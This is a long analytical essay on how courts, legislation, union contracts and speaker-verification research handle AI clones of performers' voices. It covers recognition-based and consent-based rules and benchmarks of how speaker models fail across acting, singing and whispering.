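The New York statute forbids using the "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice of any living person" in advertising or trade without written consent. Unlike the *Midler* tort, it does not require the voice to be widely known. Lovo argued that the statute did not cover digital replicas of living people. Oetken disagreed. New York courts had already accepted cartoons and computer-generated avatars as pictures if the person was recognisable, and he saw no reason to interpret "voice" more narrowly.

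Lovo's invented names did not help it either. New York courts had dismissed earlier claims over fictional characters who shared some traits with a real person, but Oetken distinguished these from the wholesale copying of a voice. He conceded that a voice might be a combination of lower-level traits such as tone and pitch, but the legislature had chosen to protect the voice, and the actors alleged that Lovo had copied theirs as a whole. This distinction helps developers who offer adjustable synthetic voices, because sharing a performer's pitch or pace alone should not be enough for liability, though Oetken did not have to decide how many shared traits amount to copying a voice.

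He reads "voice" differently from how Noonan read it in California's statute, but the two readings are easier to reconcile than they seem. The commercial used Hedwig's own voice, whereas Lovo allegedly made the Kyle Snow voice directly from Lehrman's recordings, with no other speaker involved. A model that imitated Midler after training only on recordings of Hedwig would be a harder case, because listeners might well mistake its output for Midler even though Hedwig had supplied the voice.

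The trademark ruling also shows that recognition is sometimes not enough. Oetken compared the actors' voices to photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth in a calendar. Everyone recognised Ruth, but the pictures were the contents of the calendar and did not indicate who had made it. Similarly, the actors' voices were the service that clients bought. He also worried that the plaintiffs' theory would let them sue a new voice actor who happened to sound very like Lehrman or Sage, because the Lanham Act does not require intent.

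Claims under the New York statute normally expire one year after first publication, and Lovo first used the voices well over a year before the actors sued. But a clone keeps producing new speech, and Oetken accepted that each new use might restart the one-year period. The actors estimated that projects using Lehrman's voice could number in the hundreds of thousands, too many for any court to examine one by one.

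### Greene v. Google

Lovo admitted that it had made its voices from the actors' recordings, but Google denies making a voice from recordings of David Greene, a former host of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*. Greene sued in January 2026 over the male host in Audio Overviews, a NotebookLM feature that turns a user's documents into a podcast-like conversation. In his complaint, *Greene v. Google LLC* (Greene, 2026), he alleges that the product mimics his "delivery, cadence, and persona" and quotes a media observer who thought the host "sounded eerily like" him. *Former NPR Host Sues Google Over AI Voice* (Media Confidential, 2026) reports that the alleged copying extends to filler words such as "uh".

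Cadence and filler words are close to what the *Waits* defendants called style. If Greene could show only that the host pauses and hesitates as he does, Google could reply that many broadcasters talk that way. His complaint also cites the sound and tone of the voice, so he does not have to rely on manner alone. Still, a cloning model can copy many habits from conversational speech, and listeners may rely heavily on those habits to decide who is talking.

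The suit also cites a forensic analysis by an unnamed AI company, which gave 53–60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on Greene's recordings, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Taken at face value as a probability, that would just about meet the usual "more likely than not" standard in an American civil case, but the number means little without knowing how often the same software gives such a score to unrelated broadcasters. It is also evidence of where the voice came from, not of how many listeners would take the host for Greene, since a sound-alike who had never heard him could conceivably fool most of them.

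Google says the voice is based on a paid professional actor. If so, Greene's claim under California's statute may face the same obstacle Midler did, because the actor supplied the voice. For his common-law claim, he would need to show under *Midler* that Google deliberately imitated him. A chance resemblance would not be enough. No instructions like those Young & Rubicam gave Hedwig have been made public yet.

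The courts have so far decided only which court should hear the case. Google (2026) moved it to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about the copying of sound recordings, which federal copyright law governs. Vondran Legal reports that Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to California state court on 23 July 2026. Under the *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026), Greene's claims concern his likeness in what the product generates, not the copying of recordings to build it. Breyer therefore did not need to decide whether the host sounds like Greene or whether Google had used his broadcasts.

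The recognition view is therefore more important to the case than it might seem from the complaint. Greene alleges at length that Google trained on his voice, and proof of that would be strong evidence of deliberate imitation. But he avoided federal copyright law because his claims depend on the resulting voice. A developer cannot assume that clean training data will protect it from such a claim.

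### Rulings in Germany and China, and a bill in Congress

Courts outside the United States have reached similar results through personality rights, which protect a person's identity without requiring commercial fame. In August 2025 the regional court Landgericht Berlin II ordered a YouTube creator to pay the dubbing actor Manfred Lehmann 4,000 euros for using, in two videos, an AI-generated voice that resembled his. The money represented the licence fee Lehmann might have charged.

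German audiences know Lehmann best as the voice of Bruce Willis, though he has dubbed other stars too. Many viewers could recognise his voice instantly but think of Willis. His case suggests that listeners can recognise a performer without knowing the performer's name. That would help other dubbing and voice actors, but it is less clear how it would help an actor whose audience connects each voice with a different character.

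The Beijing Internet Court described the relevant listeners more precisely in April 2024, in a case brought by a voice artist surnamed Yin. It treated a synthetic voice as identifiable if the general public, or the public in a relevant field, could connect it with a particular person through its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. The court found that the AI voice met this test and ordered 250,000 yuan in compensation. Including the public in a relevant field matters for people like Yin, whose colleagues and clients may know her voice far better than the general public does. By counting intonation and pronunciation, the test also covers some of what American courts might set aside as style.

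The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the United States, targets digital replicas. The version senators introduced in April 2025 defines a digital replica as a new, highly realistic computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". The definition covers cases where the person did not actually perform, and cases where they did but someone materially changed the fundamental character of the performance. It excludes authorised sampling, remixing and remastering.

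This drops the requirement that a voice be distinctive or widely known, so a little-known narrator could qualify. It also excludes human impressionists like Hedwig and Carter, because the replica must be computer-generated. But it does not specify who must find the voice readily identifiable. A clone of an actor's voice in her most famous role would presumably qualify, but a clone of her voice in an accent she used once on stage might be just as realistic yet identifiable to almost nobody. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted on 18 June 2026 to send the bill to the full Senate, and it would need to pass both chambers and be signed by the president to become law.

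### Using recognition as a developer's rule

The recognition test is useful to a developer because it covers registers that nobody has enrolled and can clear a voice that software scores as similar but nobody mistakes for the performer. It is also close to what performers complain about, as Waits's calls to his friends show.

A developer could even apply this test before release. Tracy-Locke's staff did so informally when they heard Carter and thought of Waits, and they had an alternative version ready to broadcast. A company that offers twenty preset voices could play each one to a panel and replace any that listeners took for a real performer. This would be cheap compared with a lawsuit, and it would have been an obvious precaution for a product with one default male host.

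The developer would still have to choose the panel, and the result could depend almost entirely on that choice. Suppose a preset voice resembles the villain in an animated series. Of 100 people who know the series, 80 say that the villain's actor is speaking, and of 100 who do not, 6 guess the same actor. If 2% of the public know the series, the expected share for the public as a whole is:

0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 6% ≈ 7.5%

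Under the *Waits* instruction, which refers to people familiar with the voice, the developer should probably withdraw it. The case for withdrawing it is much weaker if the relevant listeners are ordinary consumers. None of these courts set the percentage of listeners who must recognise the voice. It cannot be 100%, because Tang and Groh's listeners often failed to match two genuine recordings of the same person.

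The choice of clip matters just as much. The panel might not recognise the performer when the preset voice reads a recipe, but a user could make the voice recognisable by having it shout the villain's catchphrase. A developer would need to test several registers, probably with neutral words so that listeners could not identify the performer from the script. The court cases do not provide a list of registers to test because each began with a recording that someone had already published.

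A panel of listeners is impractical for a service that lets users clone any voice. Each request brings a different clip and text, and the company cannot ask a hundred people before it returns a sentence. It would need software to predict what listeners would say, and it would again have to choose a threshold for a similarity score. Courts can take years to decide. The commercial in Midler's case ran in the first half of 1986, and the Supreme Court ended the case in March 1992.

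## The view that protection should follow consent and recordings

The rule could instead depend on which recordings were used to make a synthetic voice, regardless of how it sounds. A developer would break the rule by using a performer's recordings without permission, and would have to keep a list of the recordings behind each voice, with the speakers' permission to use them. An auditor could check compliance from these records, without anyone having to choose a similarity threshold or recruit a panel of listeners.

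A rule based on consent and recordings suits performers with a wide range. It covers Anne Hathaway's interviews, songs and English accent alike because she made the recordings. It also covers voices she has never used, including expressive clones that a similarity test might miss. The reference clip stays the same whatever the model does with it, so using a clip of Hathaway without permission breaks the rule even if the resulting speech sounds nothing like her.

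The view also fits what many performers complain about. Paul Lehrman says he sold recordings to Lovo for research only. He would have much the same grievance if Lovo had altered the clone until nobody recognised him, because the company would still be selling work he had done for another purpose. Under this view, an actor who merely sounds like Lehrman could carry on working.

Television animation has the clearest example of such a rule. Live-action contracts protect actors when a digital replica is recognisable as them, which does little for an actor whose cartoon voice is not recognisably their own. The American performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a different rule in the animation agreements that ran from July 2023 to June 2026. SAG-AFTRA (2024) explained that contracts or other regular business records could establish whose voice the producer had used in a replica made through an actor's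 employment, and that the replica "need not sound like the voice actor". In 2025 the union announced a similar rule in its tentative deal with Nickelodeon.

### How developers check consent

An animation studio has its own session records, but a cloning service receives clips from strangers, so it usually relies on a recorded sentence of consent. OpenAI's English version begins "I am the owner of this voice", and the check fails if the speaker departs from the script at all. In Microsoft's version, speakers give their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice.

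The wording of a consent statement shows only that somebody agreed. To check that it was the right person, services also compare the consent recording with the training recordings. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* describes using speaker verification for this before a customer can start training a voice. This check still requires a similarity threshold, although the comparison is easier than the one a blocklist requires.

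*Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, proposes a way to avoid comparing voices. For each session, a language model writes a new sentence of consent that names the cloning model, and a second sentence on an everyday topic to supply more speech sounds. The speaker reads both into a microphone, and speech-recognition software checks the words. The cloning model can then use that recording as its reference clip, so there is no separate sample to match. Hugging Face concedes that someone could still fake the consent sentence with another speech generator.

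A valid consent recording contains little detail about what the speaker agreed to. OpenAI's consent sentence permits a synthetic voice model but doesn't mention accents, characters or uses. One recording can support several voices from the same actor, and customers can specify an accent, such as British or Irish English, in their written instructions to the model. An actor who wants to license a narrator's voice but not a comic Irish one would need a separate contract with the customer.

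These checks also cover the clip a customer uploads, not the speech used to train the underlying model. Loevy & Loevy's *Microsoft BIPA Complaint*, filed in May 2026, alleges that Microsoft built consent procedures for the voice talent in its commercial products but "built nothing" for speakers it had no commercial dealings with. If that is true, a company can carefully check consent for one performer's clip while using a model trained on the speech of many people it never asked.

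### When performers do not match themselves

The comparison can also go wrong for honest users. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises customers to speak "in a similar style" to the audio they used for training, and OpenAI tells people to keep their energy, style and accent consistent throughout a sample. Most customers can do this without thinking, but a voice actor who uploads a cartoon villain's voice and then reads the consent sentence in an ordinary speaking voice gives the software two very different registers to compare.

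In the earlier invented example about templates, the similarity score between the actor's interview voice and character voice fell below the threshold, so the service would stop the actor from cloning their own character. A threshold low enough to accept the actor might also let someone consent to the cloning of a stranger's voice.

The actor could read the consent sentence in the villain's voice. This probably works for many speaking roles, and OpenAI's script does not require a plain delivery. It is less practical for a singer who wants to license a belted chorus, or for an actor whose best-known recordings are forty years old. Hugging Face's method calls for a neutral or polite tone, so it would give the model a sample of the one register the actor may not want to sell.

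Some of these cases need a person to review the paperwork. ElevenLabs lets customers who run out of attempts try again after 24 hours, and its support staff can clear the failed attempts if everything looks correct. A false rejection is therefore mostly an inconvenience. A false acceptance is worse because the performer may not know about the request.

### OpenAI's Sky voice

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Many people thought Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had twice asked Johansson to license her voice, and on the day of the demonstration he posted the single word "her". Johansson called Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice. According to Fortune (2024), she hired lawyers, who wrote to Altman asking how the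 company had made the voice.

OpenAI answered with a history of the recordings. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | Casting call, which drew more than 400 submissions in under a week |
| May 2023 | Casting team narrows the field to 14 actors |
| June and July 2023 | The five chosen actors record in San Francisco |
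| 11 September 2023 | Altman asks Johansson to become a sixth voice; she declines a week later |
| 25 September 2023 | The five voices launch in ChatGPT |
| 10 May 2024 | Altman contacts Johansson's team again |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI introduces GPT-4o |
| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI pauses Sky |

On this account, another actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice before anyone approached Johansson. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* supports this with documents, interviews and brief recordings of the actress's first voice test, in which she sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The casting flier's description fits many people. It asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices.

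Similarity testing gave a less definite answer. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, which leaves about a dozen who were at least as close. The software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer than Johansson. Sky and Johansson had the same estimated vocal-tract length, but Sky was slightly higher, less breathy and far more expressive than Johansson's ordinary speech. The difference in expressiveness was smaller when the researchers used her performance in *Her*. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) describes a separate comparison that found no match.

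If protection depends on whose recordings were used, the Sky case is easy to resolve. OpenAI didn't use Johansson's or Hathaway's voice, and the woman whose voice it used had agreed. She said the criticism felt personal at times because "it's just my natural voice and I've never been compared to her" by people who know her well. OpenAI had promised to pay its voice actors for as long as it used their voices, so pausing Sky may have cost her money.

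A hired performer's consent would not necessarily settle the matter in court. Ula Hedwig also consented, but the advertisers were still liable to Bette Midler because they had told Hedwig to imitate her. OpenAI's casting history is useful mainly because it contains no such instruction. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer interviewed by The Washington Post, thought that Altman's post and his late approach to Johansson would still need explaining, and that a jury would probably have to decide whether the voice was identifiable as hers. Google makes the same defence against David Greene, that the voice came from a hired actor.

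The dispute also shows that the company controls the evidence. OpenAI withheld the actress's name to protect her privacy and chose what to show reporters. That was reasonable, but a performer who suspects a less cooperative company might have to sue before she could see its files.

### Why copyright does not settle it

Copyright protects recordings, but it does not enforce this view against clones. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act leaves imitators free to make new recordings, and that rule applies to clones as well.

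Lehrman and Linnea Sage tried to bring Lovo's clones under copyright by describing their own voices in great detail. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) lists some of the traits they said the model could imitate, including pitch, timbre, cadence, breathiness, jitter (small variations in pitch) and shimmer (small variations in loudness). Judge Oetken replied that they were really asking for copyright in "their voices qua voices". A longer list would not have helped them, because new speech isn't a copy of their recordings even if it matches every trait.

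Copying the recordings into a training set is a separate matter, but Crowell & Moring notes that in June 2025 two California judges found, for different reasons, that training AI on copyrighted material was fair use. Film studios and game companies also usually own the copyright in the recordings they pay for, so an actor who wants a say in how they use her performances has to get it by contract.

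### What counts as a replica in a video game

Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, partly over this question. The employers had offered to require consent and payment for digital replicas that were recognisable as the performer. In a letter to members, SAG-AFTRA objected that this would exclude nearly all movement work and most voice work, including character voices, "efforts" (grunts, screams and similar sounds) and voice matching, in which one actor imitates another. Andi Norris, a member of the union's negotiating committee, described her working week in Fortune (2024): "I am a zombie, I am a soldier, I am a zombie soldier". The employers said their offer included meaningful protections.

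Members ratified an agreement in July 2025. It treats software as a vocal digital replica if the employer made it primarily from a performer's work under the agreement and uses it to generate new performances in that performer's place. The output must also be "objectively identifiable" as the performer. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech* (2025) reports that output identifiable as the performer in the role of a character meets this requirement. A second category, independently created digital replicas, includes replicas made from other recordings or by prompting a generator with the performer's name.

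The union had accepted this wording reluctantly. SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) lists "objectively identifiable" as a concession and contrasts it with "readily identifiable or attributable". Attribution through business records was what animation actors had won a year earlier. The two contracts therefore treat the same work differently:

| | Television animation, 2023–26 | Video games, 2025 |
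|---|---|---|
| Replica made from work under the contract | Records can show whose voice it was | Output must be objectively identifiable as the performer |
| Replica made in another way | Must sound like the character | Output must be objectively identifiable as the performer |

Suppose an actor records growls for one of many unnamed zombies, and the studio uses them to build a replica that growls in the sequel. Her session records would be enough under the animation rule, but the game rule would require someone to identify the growls as hers. The game rule's wording about playing a character might help if recognising the zombie is enough, but not if it sounds like every other zombie in the game. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025) points out that "objectively identifiable" has no clear definition and that output which fails the test appears to be exempt. Yet the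 pay rules count a single monster sound as a line of dialogue, which suggests that the negotiators expected some replicas to make such sounds.

Recognition does have a practical advantage for employers. According to the union, employers said during bargaining that they lose track of performances as a game develops, except for voice work and the visual performances in cinematic scenes. If so, a records test would be hard to apply to a stunt performer's movements but feasible for dialogue. The final agreement still requires some tracking. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* describes usage reports, due within 90 days of a game's release, that list the characters for which the employer used a replica and how it calculated the pay.

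For replicas that qualify, the agreement ties consent to particular performances. An employer must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use, including whether the performer is returning to an earlier role and whether the replica will generate dialogue in real time. Except for franchises, it generally cannot obtain consent for later games when it first hires the performer. Versatile actors can thus decide about each voice separately, such as by licensing a villain for one game without licensing a narrator for the next. A single template or a general consent sentence does not give them that choice.

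### Actors and the characters they play

Contracts of this kind leave open who owns a character's voice. In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who played Norm and Cliff in the sitcom *Cheers*, sued over two robots in a chain of airport bars. The operator had a licence from Paramount, which owned the show, but not from the actors. The Ninth Circuit held that actors who play fictional characters keep control over the commercial use of their own likeness. Paramount's right to license Norm did not automatically include Wendt's face. A jury would have to consider how closely the robots resembled the men.

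That line is harder to draw for voices. Wendt brought the same face to every part, but a voice actor may invent a voice for one role, and another actor can learn it when the studio recasts. The animation agreements partly avoid the problem by protecting the actor whenever an independently created replica sounds like the character. But if three actors have played the character in turn, it is not obvious which of them should have to consent.

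Darth Vader has several such claimants. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Vader to *Fortnite* who talked with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Disney, which owns the character, had licensed it, and the estate of Jones, who had died in September 2024, had agreed to the use of his voice. SAG-AFTRA nevertheless filed an unfair labour practice charge, arguing that Epic's subsidiary had replaced union work without bargaining. The union's concerns included the actors who had matched Vader's voice in earlier games. They had no claim based on recordings, because the replica imitated Jones, but they could still lose the job. Because Jones was dead, he could not read out a consent sentence, so the permission had to come from documents.

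### Sound-alikes and blended voices

A rule about recordings does not stop a developer from hiring an impressionist, because the impressionist's consent would satisfy the rule. A performer imitated this way, as Tom Waits was, would again have to rely on listeners to recognize the resemblance. There is even less to audit when a voice is made from a written description. OpenAI requires no consent recording for these voices and warns customers that they "aren't guaranteed to be unique".

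Blending causes a similar problem when the owners of the blended voices have all agreed. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, one licensed actor is at (1, 0), another is at (0.28, 0.96), and a protected performer is at (0.8, 0.6). Each actor scores 0.80 against the performer, so neither matches her at a threshold of 0.85. If the developer adds the two actors' embeddings and rescales the sum to length 1, the result is (0.8, 0.6), the same as the performer's embedding. Real voices will rarely combine to give an exact match, but a developer with hundreds of licensed speakers has many combinations to try.

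The people in the blend may also lose protection. Under the video game agreement, a vocal replica must come primarily from one performer's work, so an equal mixture of ten performers would not qualify. The film and television contract that SAG-AFTRA members ratified in 2026 separates replicas from "synthetic performers", which are wholly generated and do not replicate anyone in particular. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* quotes the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, as saying there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". The main difference is that a replica is based on a performer who has consent rights and is owed money.

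When there is no individual performer to ask for consent, the union has turned to collective bargaining. Under the 2023 animation agreements, producers had to notify the union and bargain with it whenever they used a synthetic voice instead of an actor. They also had to get consent from every performer whose name they typed into a generator, even if they combined several names to make one voice. A producer who described the same voice without naming anyone would not have needed consent under that provision.

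## Does a voice stay identifiable across a performer's range?

Blocklists and consent checks need software that can match a performer's recordings even when she sounds different in each one. Most tests of speaker verification use interviews, in which people talk fairly calmly in their own voices. A few researchers have instead tested film acting, character voices, singing and whispering. The software usually does worse on these, but how much worse depends on the register and on the speech it was trained on.

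### Film roles

The VoxMovies error rates date from 2020, and better models have since appeared, but the dataset still allows an unusually direct comparison between interviews and acting. Brown and colleagues took clips from 1,452 films and matched the faces in them to people who also appear in VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity interviews. They kept segments of at least two seconds where the lip movements matched the sound. They then checked the test set's labels by hand, found more than 99% correct, and removed the incorrect ones.

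Because the same people appear in both collections, Brown and colleagues could pair two interviews, an interview with a film, or two films. Half of the film-test pairs came from one speaker and half from different speakers. The best of their four models had these equal error rates:

| Same-speaker pairs | Different-speaker pairs | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two interviews | Two interviews | 1.05% |
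| Two clips from one film | Two film clips | 6.09% |
| An interview and a film clip | Two film clips | 9.23% |
| Clips from two different films | Two film clips | 10.47% |

Matching an actor's voice across two film roles was harder than matching a role to an interview. This makes sense if the actor's ordinary voice lies somewhere between the roles. If so, a template built from interviews might work better than one built from a single famous role.

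Another model, choosing among 485 people, identified the speaker correctly in 89.47% of interview clips but only 52.23% of film clips. The drop varied greatly between actors. Samuel L. Jackson's score fell from 100% to 72.88% (43 of his 59 film clips), while Anne Hathaway's fell from 90% to 29.17% (7 of 24). Brown and colleagues suggest that Hathaway's several accents may explain her low score. With so few clips, the percentages for individual actors are imprecise, but a filter could clearly work tolerably for one actor and fail for another.

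Background sound, as well as acting, can change between an interview and a film. VoxMovies draws on key scenes, which often have background music, crowds or fighting, and the models had learned only from interviews. The clips can also be very short. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 publicly available speaker models in 11 kinds of conditions. On short clips from VoxCeleb, the average error rate was 4.7% with three seconds of speech and 31.2% with half a second. A video-game actor's grunts could therefore be hard to match simply because they are short.

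Comparing the film tests with each other removes part of this problem, since every clip in the second and fourth rows of the table comes from a film. The error rate is still more than four points higher when the two clips come from different films. Brown and colleagues attribute this to actors changing their voices most between films. But two clips from one film also share a sound mix and perhaps music, which could make the software score them as more similar whoever is speaking. To isolate the effect of acting, someone would have to record the same people in several roles under the same conditions.

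### Character voices

Yamamoto and colleagues came close to doing this with ten female voice actors, who each performed the same text in five character styles. Kato (2026) reports their results in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*. A speaker model trained on VoxCeleb had an equal error rate of 2.60% when both recordings were in the same style and 25.10% when the styles differed. The words could not explain the difference. Ten actors is a small sample, but this is better evidence about acting than the film tests.

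A larger benchmark from 2015 tested whether software could recognise voice actors in new roles. It contained 19 hours of speech from 114 professionals playing 647 characters. Each system was trained on some of an actor's characters and tested on others. A neural network identified the right actor for 63.5% of utterances, compared with less than 1% by chance, and had an equal error rate of 17.1%. An older statistical method, given the same recordings, identified the right actor only 13.6% of the time and had an equal error rate of 39.7%, so it missed much of the identifying information in the recordings.

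More recent work has tried to train models directly on acted speech. 覃, 励 and colleagues, in *刻意伪装场景下的说话人确认* ("Speaker verification in deliberately disguised scenarios", 2024), collected 205,649 clips of 694 performers from Chinese films, including 134 dubbing actors. They kept only people who appeared in at least three films. For a harder test, they used a Chinese television contest in which celebrities dub scenes and try to hide their identities from the audience.

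Part of their method was to train on pairs. The network receives an ordinary clip *n* and an acted clip *d* from the same person, along with clips from other people. For each pair, the training minimises

loss = −ln [ exp(s(*n*, *d*)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(*n*, *k*)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity score, the sum runs over *d* and the other people's clips, and τ is a constant that controls how much the most similar of those people's clips matter. Suppose τ = 0.1, the acted clip scores 0.6, and two strangers' clips score 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is 0.33. If training raises the acted clip's score to 0.8 and leaves the strangers' scores unchanged, the loss falls to 0.05. The network therefore learns to place a person's ordinary and acted speech close together while keeping other people's speech farther away.

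The researchers added this pairing and the new recordings in stages:

| Training | Error rate, two different English-language films | Error rate, Chinese dubbing contest |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews only | 12.1% | 18.7% |
| Plus VoxMovies training clips | 11.2% | 17.5% |
| Plus training on pairs | 9.9% | 17.5% |
| Plus Chinese films | 7.0% | 11.6% |

Training on Chinese films improved the results on VoxMovies as well as the dubbing contest. VoxMovies is mostly in English, so the model had apparently learned something about acted speech or film sound that carried over between languages. Some of the improvement in the contest could also come from training on Chinese speech, since the earlier training speech was mostly English. The model still got more than one in ten contest decisions wrong.

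### Three speakers with 79 voices

*Speech After Gender* (Netzorg, Cote and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset in which speakers recorded how they changed their voices, which film and voice actors do not usually do. Three trans-feminine voice teachers read six sentences at low, medium and high settings of pitch, resonance and weight, which give 27 combinations. Resonance depends on the shape of the throat, mouth and nose. Weight is the sound quality that the teachers associate with how much of the vocal folds vibrates. Two teachers recorded all 27 combinations, and the third left out two to avoid straining their voice.

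Two widely used speaker models had equal error rates of 21.5% and 29.0% on these recordings, compared with 0.80% and 0.92% on VoxCeleb. The models also did well on another collection they had not been trained on, so unfamiliar recordings alone don't explain the errors. Film music doesn't explain them either, because the recordings had none. Each teacher used a different microphone, which may even have helped the software tell the teachers apart.

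Netzorg and colleagues measured the distance between two voices by adding up the changes in the three settings. A change from low to high counts as two, so changing all three settings that far gives a distance of six. As the distance grew, the software's accuracy on pairs from the same speaker fell towards zero. Three expert speakers can't represent performers in general, and most roles probably don't require such extreme changes. But the result shows that someone can defeat a speaker model by controlling their voice, without electronic processing.

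The fall towards zero also shows why equal error rates can overstate how well a blocklist would work, since the threshold used to calculate them can change with the register. Netzorg and colleagues measured accuracy by distance using each model's default threshold. A deployed filter would also have a fixed threshold, and if a developer had chosen it using interviews, the filter might miss far more than 29% of a performer's more unusual voices.

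### Singing, whispering and shouting

Singers hold vowels longer than speakers do and use a wider range of pitch. *Tutti* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that generates songs with several singers, gives some numbers on how this affects speaker software. To check that a verse usually has one singer, Chen and colleagues compared clips of about three seconds from the same verse, using roughly 10,000 songs and a speaker model trained on speech. The average similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.28 for clips from different songs. They note that two clips of one person speaking often score above 0.7.

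The two groups of singing scores overlap a good deal. If both followed bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, a threshold of 0.4 would miss about 25% of the pairs from one verse and accept about 22% of the pairs from different songs. A threshold of 0.6, which might be reasonable for speech, would accept only about 2% of the different-song pairs but miss about 63% of the same-verse pairs. So a developer who used a speech threshold for songs could miss most clones of a singer, even if the template included her singing.

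These figures have several weaknesses as evidence about singers. Some clips from the same verse overlapped in time, which makes them more alike. Chen and colleagues also began by assuming that each verse had one singer, which was what they wanted to establish. Most importantly for a blocklist, they didn't compare anyone's singing with the same person's speech. A verse is also a fairly narrow sample of a singer's range, so matching an interview to a belted chorus is probably harder than matching two parts of one verse.

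Whispering removes the vibration of the vocal folds, so a whisper has no ordinary pitch for the software to use. Shouting keeps the vibration but changes its pitch and loudness. *InterBias-SV* tested 12 speaker models on recordings of normal, shouted and whispered speech. The ranges below depend on which recording came first in the comparison:

| Registers compared | Average equal error rate |
|---|---|
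| Normal and normal | 14.8% |
| Shouted and shouted | 14.8% |
| Whispered and whispered | 15.7% |
| Normal and shouted | 16.2–17.1% |
| Normal and whispered | 20.9% |
| Shouted and whispered | 21.2–21.7% |

Shouting made surprisingly little difference. Whispering added about six points to the average error rate when the other recording was normal speech, but only about one point when both were whispers. Error rates varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points, so some of the 12 did very badly even on normal speech. The order of the averages is therefore more informative than their values, and a developer would need to test the model it intended to use.

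*Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to adapt an older system to whispers. The adaptation reduced the error rate by 3.79 percentage points when the registers did not match, but made the system slightly worse under normal conditions. Developers face the same kind of trade-off when they adapt models to films and to emotional speech.

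### Emotion, disguise and ageing

Emotion seems to matter less in everyday speech than in performance. *Improving Speaker Verification Robustness with Synthetic Emotional Utterances* (Koditala, Ju and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of people's daily activities and found an error rate 1.3% higher for emotional speech than for neutral speech. About 90% of the training recordings were neutral, so the model had little angry or joyful speech to learn from.

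Koditala and colleagues tried to correct this by converting neutral recordings into happy and angry ones while keeping the speaker's identity. Adding 15 of each per speaker cut the error rate on emotional speech by a relative 3.64% and raised the rate on neutral speech by 1.18%. Both changes are small. The improvement on emotional speech may have been limited because the synthetic anger was not varied enough, or because mild everyday emotion left little room for improvement. Acted emotion can be a bigger problem, as the earlier *InterBias-SV* results for surprised speech showed.

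People without professional training can also disguise their voices from speaker-recognition software. González Hautamäki, Kanervisto and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Voice Disguise by Age Modification*, asked 60 Finnish speakers to sound like an old person and then like a child. For women, the equal error rate of an older speaker-recognition system rose from 5.05% to 24.38% for the old voice and 31.68% for the child voice. For men, it rose from 2.82% to 19.45% and 30.10%.

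Many of these impressions were not very convincing. Listeners usually thought that men imitating children sounded older than their real age. A voice template can therefore stop working even when the actor does not sound like a believable new person. These figures come from a system built in 2018 or earlier, and modern models would probably do better.

The kind of disguise matters too. 覃 and colleagues describe an older experiment in which 20 male students tried ten disguises. Whispering and wearing a mask interfered most with recognition, while a foreign accent interfered very little. This gives some reason to look at Hathaway's singing and emotional scenes, as well as her accents, to explain her low score. Accents could still explain it, because the developers had designed the system in the experiment to work across languages and dialects.

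A voice changes with age even when the speaker isn't disguising it. Two test sets in OpenSVBench use recordings of each person made at different times. On these tests, two models with the same basic design had error rates of 3.6% when trained on VoxCeleb interviews and 12.3% when trained on Chinese speakers. Other models ranked in almost the same order on both test sets, so the better ones may cope with ageing fairly reliably. An actor's early recordings could therefore be less of a problem than her character voices, at least if she used her normal voice in both the early and later recordings.

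### How far newer models have closed the gap

Speaker recognition systems now make very few errors on interviews. Shangguan and colleagues cite a current system with an equal error rate of 0.14% on the standard VoxCeleb test, compared with 1.05% for the best model in the 2020 VoxMovies experiments. Progress on acted speech has been slower. In 2020, the lowest error rate for matching voices across different films was 9.35%, after Brown and colleagues had adapted their best model and its scores to film speech. In 2024, training on Chinese films reduced a different model's error rate from 12.1% to 7.0%. Given its high starting error rate, that model was probably not the strongest available, so a better network with the same training might go lower.

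Contest results do little to fill this gap. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) reports that the organisers added VoxMovies clips to their 2020 test, which mixed film pairs, interview pairs and pairs with one clip from each. A single score for such a test does not show how well a system recognises actors. In 2021 the organisers added a further difficulty by including pairs in several languages.

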